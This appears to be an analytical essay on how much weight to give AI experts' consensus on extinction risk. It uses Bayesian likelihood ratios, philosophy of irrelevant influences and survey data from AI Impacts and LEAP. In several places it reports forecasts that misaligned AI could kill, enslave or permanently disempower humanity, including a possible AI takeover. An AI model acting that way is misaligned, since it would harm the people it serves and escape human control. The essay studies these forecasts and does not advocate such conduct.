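# How much weight to give expert consensus, and how much to its social causes, in forecasts of AI risk

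## Expert agreement and the social causes behind it

Forecasts of AI risk estimate what future artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do, when, and how likely they are to cause a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction. There is no record of past AI catastrophes on that scale, so the estimates rest mostly on judgement, and the public hears most about the judgements of people who build or study AI. Many of them expect very capable systems soon and see a real chance of disaster. Most people who need a view cannot check the technical reasoning, so they have to decide how much weight to give to who believes what, knowing that people also come to share a belief because they copy each other, join groups that already hold it, or depend on it for their pay and standing.

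Many readers met this problem in the autumn of 2026. In September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at the leading AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by 2030. Within two days Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) had collected warnings from nine AI experts. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, reports that Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. In November Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, relayed experts' view that superintelligent AI, far more capable than any human, might arrive as soon as 2027.

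Tim Gowers (2026), a mathematician outside the field, explains in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he joined the scientific advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he did not know how worried he ought to be. He had always worried more about climate change, but he knew that many very intelligent people disagreed with him and that he had given AI much less thought than climate.

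Here, an expert is someone with training relevant to a claim or inside access to the evidence for it. An insider is someone who works at a company or institute that develops or tests the most capable AI systems. Hubinger is one, and Coxon was one until September. Expert consensus is wide agreement on a claim among experts, and the phrase means little unless it is clear which group is meant and what share of it agrees. The social causes of a belief are whatever leads people to hold or voice it other than evidence that it is true. They include copying, selection into a group, pay, reputation and loyalty.

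### Defer or discount

Deference means adopting other people's estimate because of who they are, without checking the argument. The journalist Ezra Klein came close to recommending it when he interviewed Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, and repeatedly asked how Huang could disagree with pioneers like Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for the deep learning methods behind current AI. People who follow the subject closely often defer openly. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* offers model sentences for admitting it. In one of them, the speaker adopts the researcher Ajeya Cotra's dates because Cotra seems to have thought about the question the most.

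The opposite answer is to discount the agreement entirely, as some do because they regard it as a sales pitch. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering enormous share offerings, and suggests that a technology described as able to end civilisation will also sound able to answer email. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), calls the warnings "criti-hype", Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that depends on hype and adds to it. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, describes extinction as a story that the AI industry has imposed.

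Others see a shared ideology behind the agreement. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, Karpf (2026) writes that nearly everyone in AI safety also belongs to the Rationalists, an online movement devoted to clearer reasoning, and likens its place in Silicon Valley to that of Scientology in Hollywood. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, also blames the companies' ideological commitment to superintelligence. Still others see mainly a small circle whose members hear each other and few outsiders. When Wennerberg asked at a book talk by the technology critic Paris Marx why activists who fear extinction have so little in common with protesters against data centres, the audience laughed.

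Karpf and Seymour both accept that the alarmed insiders mean what they say. Coxon's resignation is arguably proof of sincerity, but such proof does not answer Karpf and Seymour, because people can sincerely hold beliefs they picked up from their colleagues.

Experts disagree about AI risk, so a reader who wants to defer to them has to choose which ones to follow. Hinton is alarmed, but Yann LeCun, who shared the same award, is not. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that even colleagues with the same training and data often come to very different views of risk and of timelines (forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability). Choosing a forecast midway between two camps isn't safe either. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute,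 told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that nothing guarantees the true answer lies between the groups' estimates.

A forecast may also depend on things outside the expert's field. Bryan Cantrill, in The Observation Deck's *Fool's Expertise* (2026), recalls that Hinton predicted in 2016 that radiology would be finished by 2021 and urged people not to train as radiologists. Hinton knew a lot about software that reads images, but Cantrill thinks the forecast failed because it also depended on what radiologists do, and much of their work is not reading images. One failed forecast is weak evidence about Hinton, but Cantrill's point about the limits of expertise is a good one. It applies as much to his own confidence about the future of humanity as to Hinton's.

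Deference creates a further problem when many people defer at once. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* says that a post declaring humanity almost certain to die soon moved many readers, despite containing no substantial arguments, because Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of that view, had written it. Someone who then treats those readers' alarm as additional evidence is counting Yudkowsky's opinion again. *Why should I have opinions about AI timelines* adds that people who defer blindly cannot update an estimate when the facts behind it change, because they never learned which facts it depended on.

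Discounting expert agreement because of its social causes is no better as a general rule. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) makes a strong case against the view that warnings about AI risk are a sales pitch. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was discussing the danger in 2013, before he worked in the technology industry. Coxon and others gave up large sums of money. Researchers without company ties worry too. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 conference authors, mostly academics, over half gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control.

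That evidence counts heavily against the idea that companies invented the fear to sell software. It counts less against the idea that the fear is a creed, because Amodei's 2013 discussion was with Yudkowsky, among others, as someone who suspects a creed would expect. The survey is stronger evidence against a creed, since half of 1,580 conference authors are unlikely to belong to one online movement.

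Every party to the dispute has social causes for its beliefs, which is the bigger problem with discounting. Huang, who sounds calm, sells the chips. LeCun, who is not worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. The laughter at Marx's talk was a social signal too, and it showed anyone in the room who privately took extinction seriously that they risked ridicule by saying so. A reader who rejects every belief with a social cause has nobody left to listen to. Philosophers call an attempt to refute a belief by exposing its origins a debunking argument, and such an argument needs more than the origins to work. Newport also argues on technical grounds that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence and that larger language models will not be enough. But a reader who cannot check Anthropic's reasoning cannot check Newport's either, and has to treat it as one more expert opinion.

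### How far agreement should move a reader

Both answers are claims about the strength of a piece of evidence, and probability theory gives a way to state them exactly. A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim, such as the claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist by 2035. AGI here means AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive work, but surveys define it in different ways, so any real figure needs its own definition beside it. If a reader starts with a credence of 10% in this claim, their prior odds are 1 to 9, or one chance for the claim against nine chances against it.

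The reader now learns that most members of some expert group expect AGI by 2035. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable this observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule says to multiply:

new odds = prior odds × (probability of the agreement if the claim is true ÷ probability of the agreement if the claim is false)

Suppose the reader thinks there was an 80% chance of such a majority if AGI is coming by 2035, and a 20% chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. This raises the odds from 1 to 9 to 4 to 9, which is a probability of 4 ÷ 13, or about 31%. The table keeps the 80% fixed and varies the 20%.

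| What the reader thinks of the group | Chance of agreement if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | New credence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Almost never wrong together | 1% | 80 | 90% |
| Well informed, sometimes wrong together | 20% | 4 | 31% |
| Would probably have agreed anyway | 60% | 1.33 | 13% |
| Would have agreed whatever the facts | 80% | 1 | 10% |

Social causes such as copying, selection and pay raise the probability in the second column, that the group would agree even if the claim were false. The bottom row shows full discounting, which requires the reader to believe that the facts about AI made no difference to what the experts concluded. The top row shows deference, at least if the experts' own credence is about 90% and the reader adopts it. To move from 10% to 90%, the reader has to think that such a majority had only about a 1% chance of forming if the claim were false.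 Both positions are extreme, and people who take them seldom defend the number they imply. Moving below 10% would require the even stranger assumption that the group is more likely to agree when the claim is false than when it is true.

The calculation also shows that the strength of the evidence depends on exactly what was observed. The fact that some experts think superintelligence may arrive next year is almost worthless as evidence, because in a field with thousands of researchers some will think so whether or not it is about to happen. The existence of nine alarmed experts is also weak evidence if an editor picked them for being alarmed, though their arguments may be excellent. The stated share of a stated group that holds a view can be stronger evidence, because it could have turned out differently.

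Two readers who agree about all this can still reach very different probabilities if their priors differ. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) defends a default scepticism towards claims of unprecedented change, arguing that crazy things rarely happen. A reader who starts at 1% instead of 10% and accepts the same likelihood ratio of 4 ends at about 4%.

### Capability, timing and risk

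What people call "the experts' view of AI" combines at least three forecasts: what AI will be able to do, when it will be able to do it, and whether it will cause a catastrophe. These forecasts require different knowledge, and they differ in how soon and how clearly experts find out that they were wrong.

Some capability forecasts can be clearly tested. In a 2022 tournament, a group of superforecasters, generalists with a record of accuracy in forecasting contests, gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Williams notes that one did so in July 2025. The result was visible within three years, and anyone who had dismissed the AI enthusiasts on this question would have done badly. A capability forecast with no date is safer for the forecaster because it can never quite be proved wrong, though events can still confirm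 it.

Feedback on timing forecasts is slower and less clear, and much depends on how the milestone is defined. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines. Hinton's radiology forecast went wrong because of the same gap between what software can do and what institutions do with it.

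Even good evidence about present capability may bear on only part of a timeline. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, drew on this finding in giving a 35–65% chance that AI would match or exceed top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts much of METR's finding but objects to the inference. People with longer timelines mostly dispute a later step that the finding does not settle, from AI that excels at AI research to AI that excels at everything, because the latter may need data that are slow to collect.

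Risk forecasts also depend on misuse, regulation and how fragile societies are, and a machine-learning researcher may know no more about these than anyone else. Karger described to Rodriguez and Harris a project that brought together 22 people, some very concerned about AI and some sceptical. The two groups nearly agreed on capability. The concerned group put the chance that AI will outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 at 88%, and the sceptics put it at 90%. But they put the risk of extinction from AI by the same date at 25% and 0.1%. We can therefore infer very little about agreement on danger from agreement that powerful AI is coming. Part of the disagreement was about timing, since the two groups put the chance of a broader set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years at 40% and 30%.

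Events will not quickly show which of these two groups is right. Karger's team looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring the groups together, but by the participants' own expectations, the best one would close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap. This is partly because surviving is likely even on the alarmed view. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction within ten years a 10% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and a reader thinks each equally likely to be right. If humanity survives the decade, an outcome the two forecasters gave chances of 90% and 99.9%, the reader's credence in the alarmed forecaster falls only from 50% to about 47%. If humanity goes extinct, no one is left to update. A higher forecast would lose slightly more credence if the predicted harm did not occur. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher whom Wennerberg quotes, put at "maybe 20%" the chance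 that within a year misaligned AI leaves people dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally. Compared with a forecast of 0.1%, a year without that outcome would lower the reader's credence in his forecast from 50% to about 44%.

Experts who learn of their mistakes within a year or two can correct them, and so can the people who listen to them. Without that feedback, a group can share an error for decades, and copying, loyalty and pay can more easily shape what its members say. The same group may therefore deserve a likelihood ratio well above 1 on next year's capabilities but much nearer to 1 on extinction. This applies to sceptics too. Superforecasters who missed the Olympiad result may still be right about catastrophe, and Karger expected no clear link between accuracy on short-run questions and concern about risk.

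To reach a defensible likelihood ratio, a reader can first decide when, if ever, the cause of a belief counts against it. The next step is to find out what the experts have said, who the insiders are, and what influences them. The reader can then estimate how many independent opinions the agreement contains, look for cascades and herding, and see how structured debate affects the disagreement. The last step before choosing a number is to check how earlier consensus about technology turned out and how accurate AI experts' own forecasts have been.

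## When the causes of a belief are evidence about its truth

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from. Suppose a man thinks the dam above his town is weak because his father, who had a grudge against its owner, often said so. That is a bad reason, but the dam may still be weak, and studying the father's grudge won't show whether it is. Likewise, if AI researchers picked up their fear of extinction from their colleagues, it does not follow that humanity is safe.

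Some causes of a belief are also good reasons for it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, describes someone who thinks a friend's baby is a boy because they remember that the baby's name is Owen. The memory both causes and supports the belief. The difficult causes are those with no bearing on whether the belief is true, which philosophers call irrelevant influences. Everyone's beliefs have some, so if they always undermined the beliefs they influence, we would have to doubt nearly everything we believe.

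### From irrelevant influence to evidence of error

*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) examines a case that troubled the philosopher G. A. Cohen. In 1961 Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, more or less on a whim. He later noticed that Oxford philosophers of his generation tended to accept a distinction between sentences that are true by meaning alone and sentences that are true because of how the world is, while Harvard philosophers who knew the same arguments tended to reject it. Cohen suspected that he held his view because he had gone to Oxford, which is no reason to think the view is correct.

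Ronald Dworkin answered such worries by saying that people can count themselves lucky if their upbringing inclined them towards what the evidence supports. Vavova objects that this would let them ignore almost any sign that they have made a mistake. Someone who learns that a hypnotist made them believe that Portland is the capital of Maine should doubt that belief, even though hypnosis has nothing to do with where the capital is.

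In Vavova's main example, an imaginary experiment, a volunteer watches a video, reads some data on pet therapy for elderly patients and comes away believing that it works. The experimenters then reveal that half the videos contained hidden cues, and that everyone who saw the cues read the data as the cues suggested. The volunteer now has about a 50% chance of having misread the data, or a little higher, because everyone who saw the cues came to believe in pet therapy and presumably some of the others did not. The volunteer can't answer this by saying that pet therapy does work and that they were lucky to escape the cues, since a volunteer who had seen the cues would say the same.

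Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good reason, independent of the belief and the arguments for it, to think they are mistaken about it. The mere possibility of error is not enough. Cohen could have kept his view if he had known that Harvard's leading philosopher was a charismatic guru and Oxford's was a bore, because the people at Harvard would then probably have been the ones who were mistaken. But he thought the two schools were equally good. Vavova rejects the stricter rule that people must have independent reason to think they are *not* mistaken, because nobody could satisfy it for all their beliefs at once.

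White suspects that the worry about a belief's causes is really about disagreement, and that Cohen was uneasy because equally able people disagreed with him. Vavova replies that if a dictator had brainwashed everyone, there would be no disagreement but just as much reason to worry. So a lack of dissenters does not by itself make a consensus trustworthy.

### How a social pull changes the evidence

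When the belief in question is other people's, the likelihood ratio determines how much to revise, which Vavova's rule does not specify. This ratio is the probability of the consensus if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Social causes count against a consensus when they raise the second probability.

Take the claim that the dam will fail within ten years unless somebody reinforces it, and a reader who gives this a 10% chance. Most of the engineers who have inspected the dam then say that it is true. In one version of the story, they work for a firm that would win the contract to reinforce it. In the other, they work for the dam's owner, who will cut their bonuses to pay for the repairs, so they have every reason to look for an innocent explanation of the cracks. The reader might assign these chances:

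| What the engineers stand to gain or lose | Chance of consensus if the claim is true | Chance of consensus if it is false | Likelihood ratio | New credence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| They win a contract | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 14% |
| They lose their bonuses | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 33% |

Both groups have money at stake, so pointing out that experts have a financial interest is not much use without saying which way it would bias their views.

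The 0.6 can be built up from simpler guesses. Suppose that without the contract these engineers would have agreed 80% of the time if the dam were weak and 20% of the time if it were sound, a ratio of 4. Now suppose there was also an even chance that the contract would have produced agreement by itself, whatever they found. The chance of agreement becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if the dam is weak and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it is sound. More generally, if *s* is the chance that the social pull would have been enough by itself, then:

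chance of consensus if false = *s* + (1 − *s*) × (chance of consensus if false, without the pull)

If *s* is the chance that a group would have agreed whatever the facts, the chance of consensus if the claim is false is at least *s*. The chance of consensus if the claim is true is at most 1, so the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 ÷ *s*. For a reader who puts *s* at 10%, the group's agreement can multiply the odds by at most 10, however brilliant its members are. A small *s* has little effect when the evidence was modest to begin with. An *s* of 1% lowers a ratio of 4 to about 3.9, and an *s* of 10% lowers it to about 2.9.

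In these terms, a debunking argument about experts is an argument that *s* is large. Their agreement is still some evidence unless *s* is 1.

Pressure against a belief doesn't always make agreement with it stronger evidence. If fear for their bonuses kept the owner's engineers quiet half the time, regardless of what they had found, the 0.9 and the 0.2 would both halve and their ratio would still be 4.5. The pressure strengthens the evidence only if it stops a larger share of false alarms than of true ones. That is plausible where people can judge how strong their evidence is and speak up only when it is strong.

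Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations but only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The whole gap need not be bias, since companies may choose to fund studies of drugs that already look promising. Still, a favourable company-sponsored report is weaker evidence than it appears, and an unfavourable one deserves special attention.

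### Agreement that adds nothing

Goldman asks how a novice can choose between experts who contradict each other. The novice can look at five things: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each of them, what third parties think of the experts' competence, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Goldman thinks track records may be the best of these, and is wary of relying on how many experts agree. For example, a guru's view should not become more credible because devoted followers share it, however many there are.

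Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule. If experts X and Y both believe a claim, the likelihood ratio for the pair is the ratio for X's belief multiplied by

P(Y believes it | X believes it, and it is true) ÷ P(Y believes it | X believes it, and it is false)

If expert Y follows expert X blindly, Y will agree whether X is right or wrong, so Y's agreement adds no evidence. The same is true if Y agrees 40% of the time in both cases. Y's agreement is evidence for X's view only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. This could be because Y ran a separate experiment, or because Y listened to X's reasons and looked for flaws X had missed. If Y would agree 90% of the time when X is right and 45% when X is wrong, Y's agreement doubles the odds that X is right. So a small group of careful, independent experts can outweigh a larger group of followers.

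Adam Elga and Thomas Kelly take opposite sides on peer disagreement, the problem of what to do when an equally capable person with the same evidence disagrees with you. Elga thinks you should move towards the other person's view, while Kelly has defended people who stand firm. Yet both accept the point about followers, since they hold that extra opinions count only so far as they are independent. Kelly remarks, in a passage quoted in Alves and Posselt's *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, that the intellectual case for Islam would be no stronger if birth rates in Muslim countries had been twice as high. A reader with no technical evidence about AI does not need to settle the peer disagreement debate, because, as Barnett points out in *Belief Dependence*, nearly everyone allows other people's opinions some force when they are the only evidence one has.

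*When experts disagree* (Coady 2007) argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general, because the formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption, and gives a qualified defence of siding with the larger number of experts. Jennifer Lackey argued against the wider consensus among philosophers in 2013. Barnett illustrates her argument with a logic exam in which Anna and Beth give different answers and Chad copies Beth. If Chad checks Beth's working first, two people have looked for mistakes in it. If he checks only that Beth is good at logic, his copying is still some evidence that she is. If he would have copied any answer, Lackey agrees that his answer is worthless as evidence, but attributes this to his irrationality rather than his dependence on Beth.

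I think Goldman's formula can handle these cases. If Chad checks Beth's working, he is more likely to agree with her when she is right than when she is wrong, so his answer has a ratio above 1. The ratio is also above 1 if he checks only her ability, because wrong answers come more often from weak logicians, whom he would have refused to copy. But Lackey's cases are a good warning against assuming that everyone who agrees with a leader is a blind follower. A young researcher who adopts Hinton's view of AI risk after reading the arguments on both sides adds some evidence, though perhaps not much.

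Agreement can also add no evidence when the people who agree have never met. Barnett imagines millions of people who judge the sex of chickens by the same method, which is right 90% of the time, and who never misapply it. If they all judge a chicken to be male, the chance that it is male is 90%, the same as if only one of them had judged it. On Barnett's account, agreement that an outsider could have predicted with certainty counts as a single judgment. A thousand AI forecasters who separately extended the same trend line by the same rule would likewise count as one.

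### When wide belief counts against a claim

Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 should leave a credence unchanged. Learning that the ratio is 1 can look like evidence against the claim if the reader has already counted the agreement in its favor. Someone who went from 10% to 33% on the word of the owner's engineers, and then learns that they all signed a statement written before anyone had inspected the dam, should go back to 10% but no lower, because going lower would be the genetic fallacy again.

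Widespread belief in a claim should lower a reader's credence in it only if the belief is more likely to be widespread when the claim is false than when it is true. This can happen when a true claim would have produced more dissent than there is. Suppose a company asks its 500 employees whether they can criticise management without fear, and all 500 say yes. If they could, a few unhappy employees would almost certainly have said no. If the chance of unanimity is 2% when the claim is true, and 20% when it is false and the staff are frightened, the likelihood ratio is 0.1, and a reader who started at 50% should end at about 9%.

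Suspiciously complete agreement usually has a milder effect. If every engineer gives an identical account of a dam that is hard to inspect, a reader may suspect that somebody told them what to say. But somebody might have done that whether the dam was weak or sound, so the suspicion moves the ratio closer to 1, not below it. Neither effect matters much for AI risk as a whole, since experts openly disagree about it, but both could matter inside a single organisation whose staff all give the same answer.

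Alarm can also make an event less likely by causing people to prevent it, which makes the forecast self-defeating. Suppose a reader thinks the dam is equally likely to be weak or sound. A weak dam will certainly fail within ten years unless the town reinforces it, and a sound one will not fail. The town will reinforce the dam if the owner's engineers agree that it is weak, and not otherwise. If they agree, the ratio of 4.5 raises the chance that it is weak to 82%. If they do not, the ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.8, or one eighth, and the chance falls to 11%. If reinforcement prevents 95% of failures, the chance that the dam fails after the alarm is 5% of 82%, or about 4%, compared with 11% without the alarm. The alarm is therefore strong evidence that the dam is weak, but also evidence that it will not fail.

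This depends on very effective precautions. If reinforcement prevented only 80% of failures, the chance of failure after the alarm would be 16%, and the alarm would be bad news in both respects. In this example the break-even point is about 86%. Nobody knows how well precautions against an AI catastrophe would work, so I don't think experts' alarm alone is much comfort. Belief that powerful AI is near could even bring it nearer by attracting investment.

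A forecaster can avoid much of the confusion by saying in advance what the forecast assumes. The same forecaster can consistently give a 10% chance of extinction if companies carry on as they are and a 2% chance once governments have reacted. But if the forecaster mentions the precautions only after the catastrophe hasn't happened, the excuse is hard to test.

### The same test for alarmed and unworried experts

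Anyone who discounts some experts' alarm because of its social causes has to apply the same test to the unworried experts. Some of them sell AI and others have spent years calling it hype, so a forecaster has to estimate how likely they would be to stay calm even if the danger were real.

Applying the test to only one side can produce a confident conclusion that the evidence doesn't support. Suppose there are two equally good groups of experts, one alarmed and one calm, and a reader who starts out thinking catastrophe is 10% likely. If the alarmed group's view multiplies the odds by 4.5 and the calm group's view divides them by 4.5, the reader stays at 10%. A reader who ignores the alarmed group because it would have been alarmed whether or not the risk was real, but never asks the same about the calm group, drops to 2.4% solely because they tested one group and not the other.

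The same test can give different results for the two groups. Goldman says that a novice with excellent evidence of bias in one expert, and none of bias in the other, is right to trust the unbiased one more. But someone who has examined the motives of AI companies and not those of their critics will know of more bad motives at the companies. Goldman also warns that a bias shared by a whole field is hard for a novice to detect, because the other experts the novice might consult have it too.

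A reader's own starting credence, whether 10% or 0.1%, also has causes, and some of them may be as irrelevant as Cohen's choice of university. A reader whose friends all find talk of extinction embarrassing would probably have started low whether or not the danger was real. Vavova's rule lets this reader keep that starting point unless they find independent reason to think their friends' embarrassment made it too low. They would then have to raise it, and replying that their friends luckily happen to be right would be no better than the volunteer's answer.

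### Are such explanations too cheap?

The obvious objection is that anyone can invent a social cause for any belief, and no evidence will ever refute it. A critic can say that an AI executive who warns of extinction is advertising the product's power, that one who is calm is protecting sales, and that an employee who gives up a fortune to warn others is a true believer. Cohnitz, in *On the Rationality of Conspiracy Theories*, describes the same habit among conspiracy theorists, who interpret all contrary evidence as further deception by the conspirators.

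Probability theory rules out part of this, because alarm and calm among insiders can't both be evidence against danger. If alarm is evidence against it, calm must be evidence for it. In the dam example, the contractors' agreement that the dam is weak raises the reader's credence only from 10% to 14%, because they would probably have agreed even if it were sound. But if they had not agreed, despite having so much to gain from a weak dam, the credence should have fallen below 3%.

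The better reply to the objection is that social explanations make predictions, at least when someone states them precisely enough:

| Proposed cause | What it predicts | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay | People with the same training and no money at stake hold the belief less often | They hold it just as often |
| Loyalty or reputation | Anonymous answers differ from public ones | The two match |
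| Copying | People adopt the belief after joining the group, and give the same reasons for it | They held it before they joined, for different reasons |
| Selection | New members arrive with the belief | New members arrive undecided |

The cancer-drug study tested the first kind of prediction, and its results supported the claim that money has an influence. The theory that AI alarm is a sales pitch has less support. It predicts that researchers with nothing to sell will be much calmer, but many of the mostly academic researchers in the 2024 survey were worried too.

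Such tests rarely isolate a single cause. For example, researchers may learn little about how pay affects the views of people who stay at AI companies by asking those who have resigned whether they are still worried, because the most worried employees may be the most likely to resign.

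## What surveys of AI experts report

Nobody keeps a list of all AI experts, so anyone who surveys them has to choose a group. The longest-running series, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, goes to researchers who have recently published in leading AI venues, mostly conferences. Katja Grace leads it at AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. The 2016 survey had 352 respondents and the 2022 survey had 738. Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods that the 2023 survey went to about 20,000 authors and that 2,778 answered, a response rate of about 15%.

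*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey that asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, assuming that science continues without major disruption.

The 50% date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey, then came forward by thirteen years in the survey a year later. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and two famous open letters about the dangers of AI all came out between the last two surveys, and the jump may owe something to both the models and the letters. Forecasts of particular abilities changed much less. Of the 32 tasks in both of those surveys, respondents expected 21 sooner than before and 11 later, and the average task came forward by only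 one year. This is a reason to be wary of the larger jump, but it doesn't prove that the mood changed more than the evidence did, because tasks already expected within a decade can't come forward by thirteen years.

Another question, which set no deadline, asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median of the 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high probabilities.

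AI Impacts collected the answers to the newest survey in the series in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. In this survey, which Alexander cited, over half gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. In 2023 the share was between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, so concern rose only slightly, if at all.

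### Newer panels and polls

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys the same group of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, and puts the same questions to superforecasters and members of the public. Its eighth wave, in April and May 2026, covered AGI. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

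The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming that this happens, the median year was 2050. Multiplying the 80% chance that it happens at all by the 50% chance that it happens by 2050 if it does gives about a 40% chance by 2050. If the chance rises steadily after that, it reaches 50% in the late 2050s. Multiplying medians is only a rough guide, but the result is closer to what the experts said than "experts expect AGI by 2050" is. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

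In LEAP's ninth wave, in May and June 2026, experts estimated the chance by 2100 of a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that their estimates depended on how fast AI improves before 2030. The median expert gave a 2% chance if progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, and a 10% chance if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. An expert who gave both estimates would put the overall chance somewhere between them.

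These figures are not directly comparable with the 5% from AI Impacts. An AI-designed plague that killed a billion people would count only for LEAP, while a permanent AI takeover that killed nobody would count only for AI Impacts.

AI safety leaders who attended a summit on preventing existential catastrophes were far more alarmed when polled in February 2026. The 59 who allowed the organisers to publish their answers gave a median probability of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, and a median date of 2033 for a 50% chance of AGI. The organisers had invited people who had devoted their careers to this danger, and people rarely do that unless they think the danger is real. The poll is therefore good evidence of safety leaders' views but poor evidence of the views of experts in general. Self-selection can have an even larger effect on a public audience. At the Harvard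 event in *Views on AI Existential Risk*, people who had come to hear about the subject gave a mean of 50.5% on a similar question before the event began.

Researchers can also expect AGI but doubt that current methods will lead to it. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people for a 2025 panel report, and 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. That result is compatible with almost any date for AGI, since researchers may develop better methods.

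In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of frontier AI, the most capable systems. Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey had disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better. But support for a slowdown is a policy preference, and it doesn't show how likely a researcher thinks extinction is. Someone who gives extinction a 2% chance may want to slow down, while someone who gives it 20% may oppose slowing down for fear that a less careful rival would take the lead.

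| Who answered, and when | Event | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 352 conference authors, 2016 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 50% by 2061 |
| 738 conference authors, 2022 | Same | 50% by 2060 |
| 1,714 of the 2,778 authors, 2023 | Same | 50% by 2047 |
| 774 of the 2,778 authors, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than workers | 50% by 2116 |
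| 1,321 of the 2,778 authors, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 1,580 conference authors, December 2024 | Extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control | Over half gave at least 10% |
| 59 AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree before 2100 that AGI exists | Median 80%; if it happens, median year 2050 |
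| LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | AI causes the deaths of over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

### Disagreement inside each group

The medians don't show how widely the experts disagree. Some of the 2023 respondents estimated how many years until machines would have a 50% chance of being able to do every task, and their raw answers appear in a reanalysis by Adamczewski (2024), *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* The median was 20 years, but about one in seven said 7 years or less, and about one in seven said 50 or more. The 43-year gap between those answers is much larger than the 13-year gap between the 2022 and 2023 results, or the three-year gap between LEAP's experts and superforecasters.

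LEAP's experts disagree about narrower questions too. As Wladawsky-Berger (2025) notes in a blog post on the panel, the top quarter expected drugs discovered by AI to make up 50% of sales of newly approved drugs in the United States in 2040, while the bottom quarter expected 10%. Sarma and colleagues cite a similar split over whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave this an 81% chance and another quarter gave it only 30%. (Live Science reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had published a solution to one of them, which its AI agents had found.)

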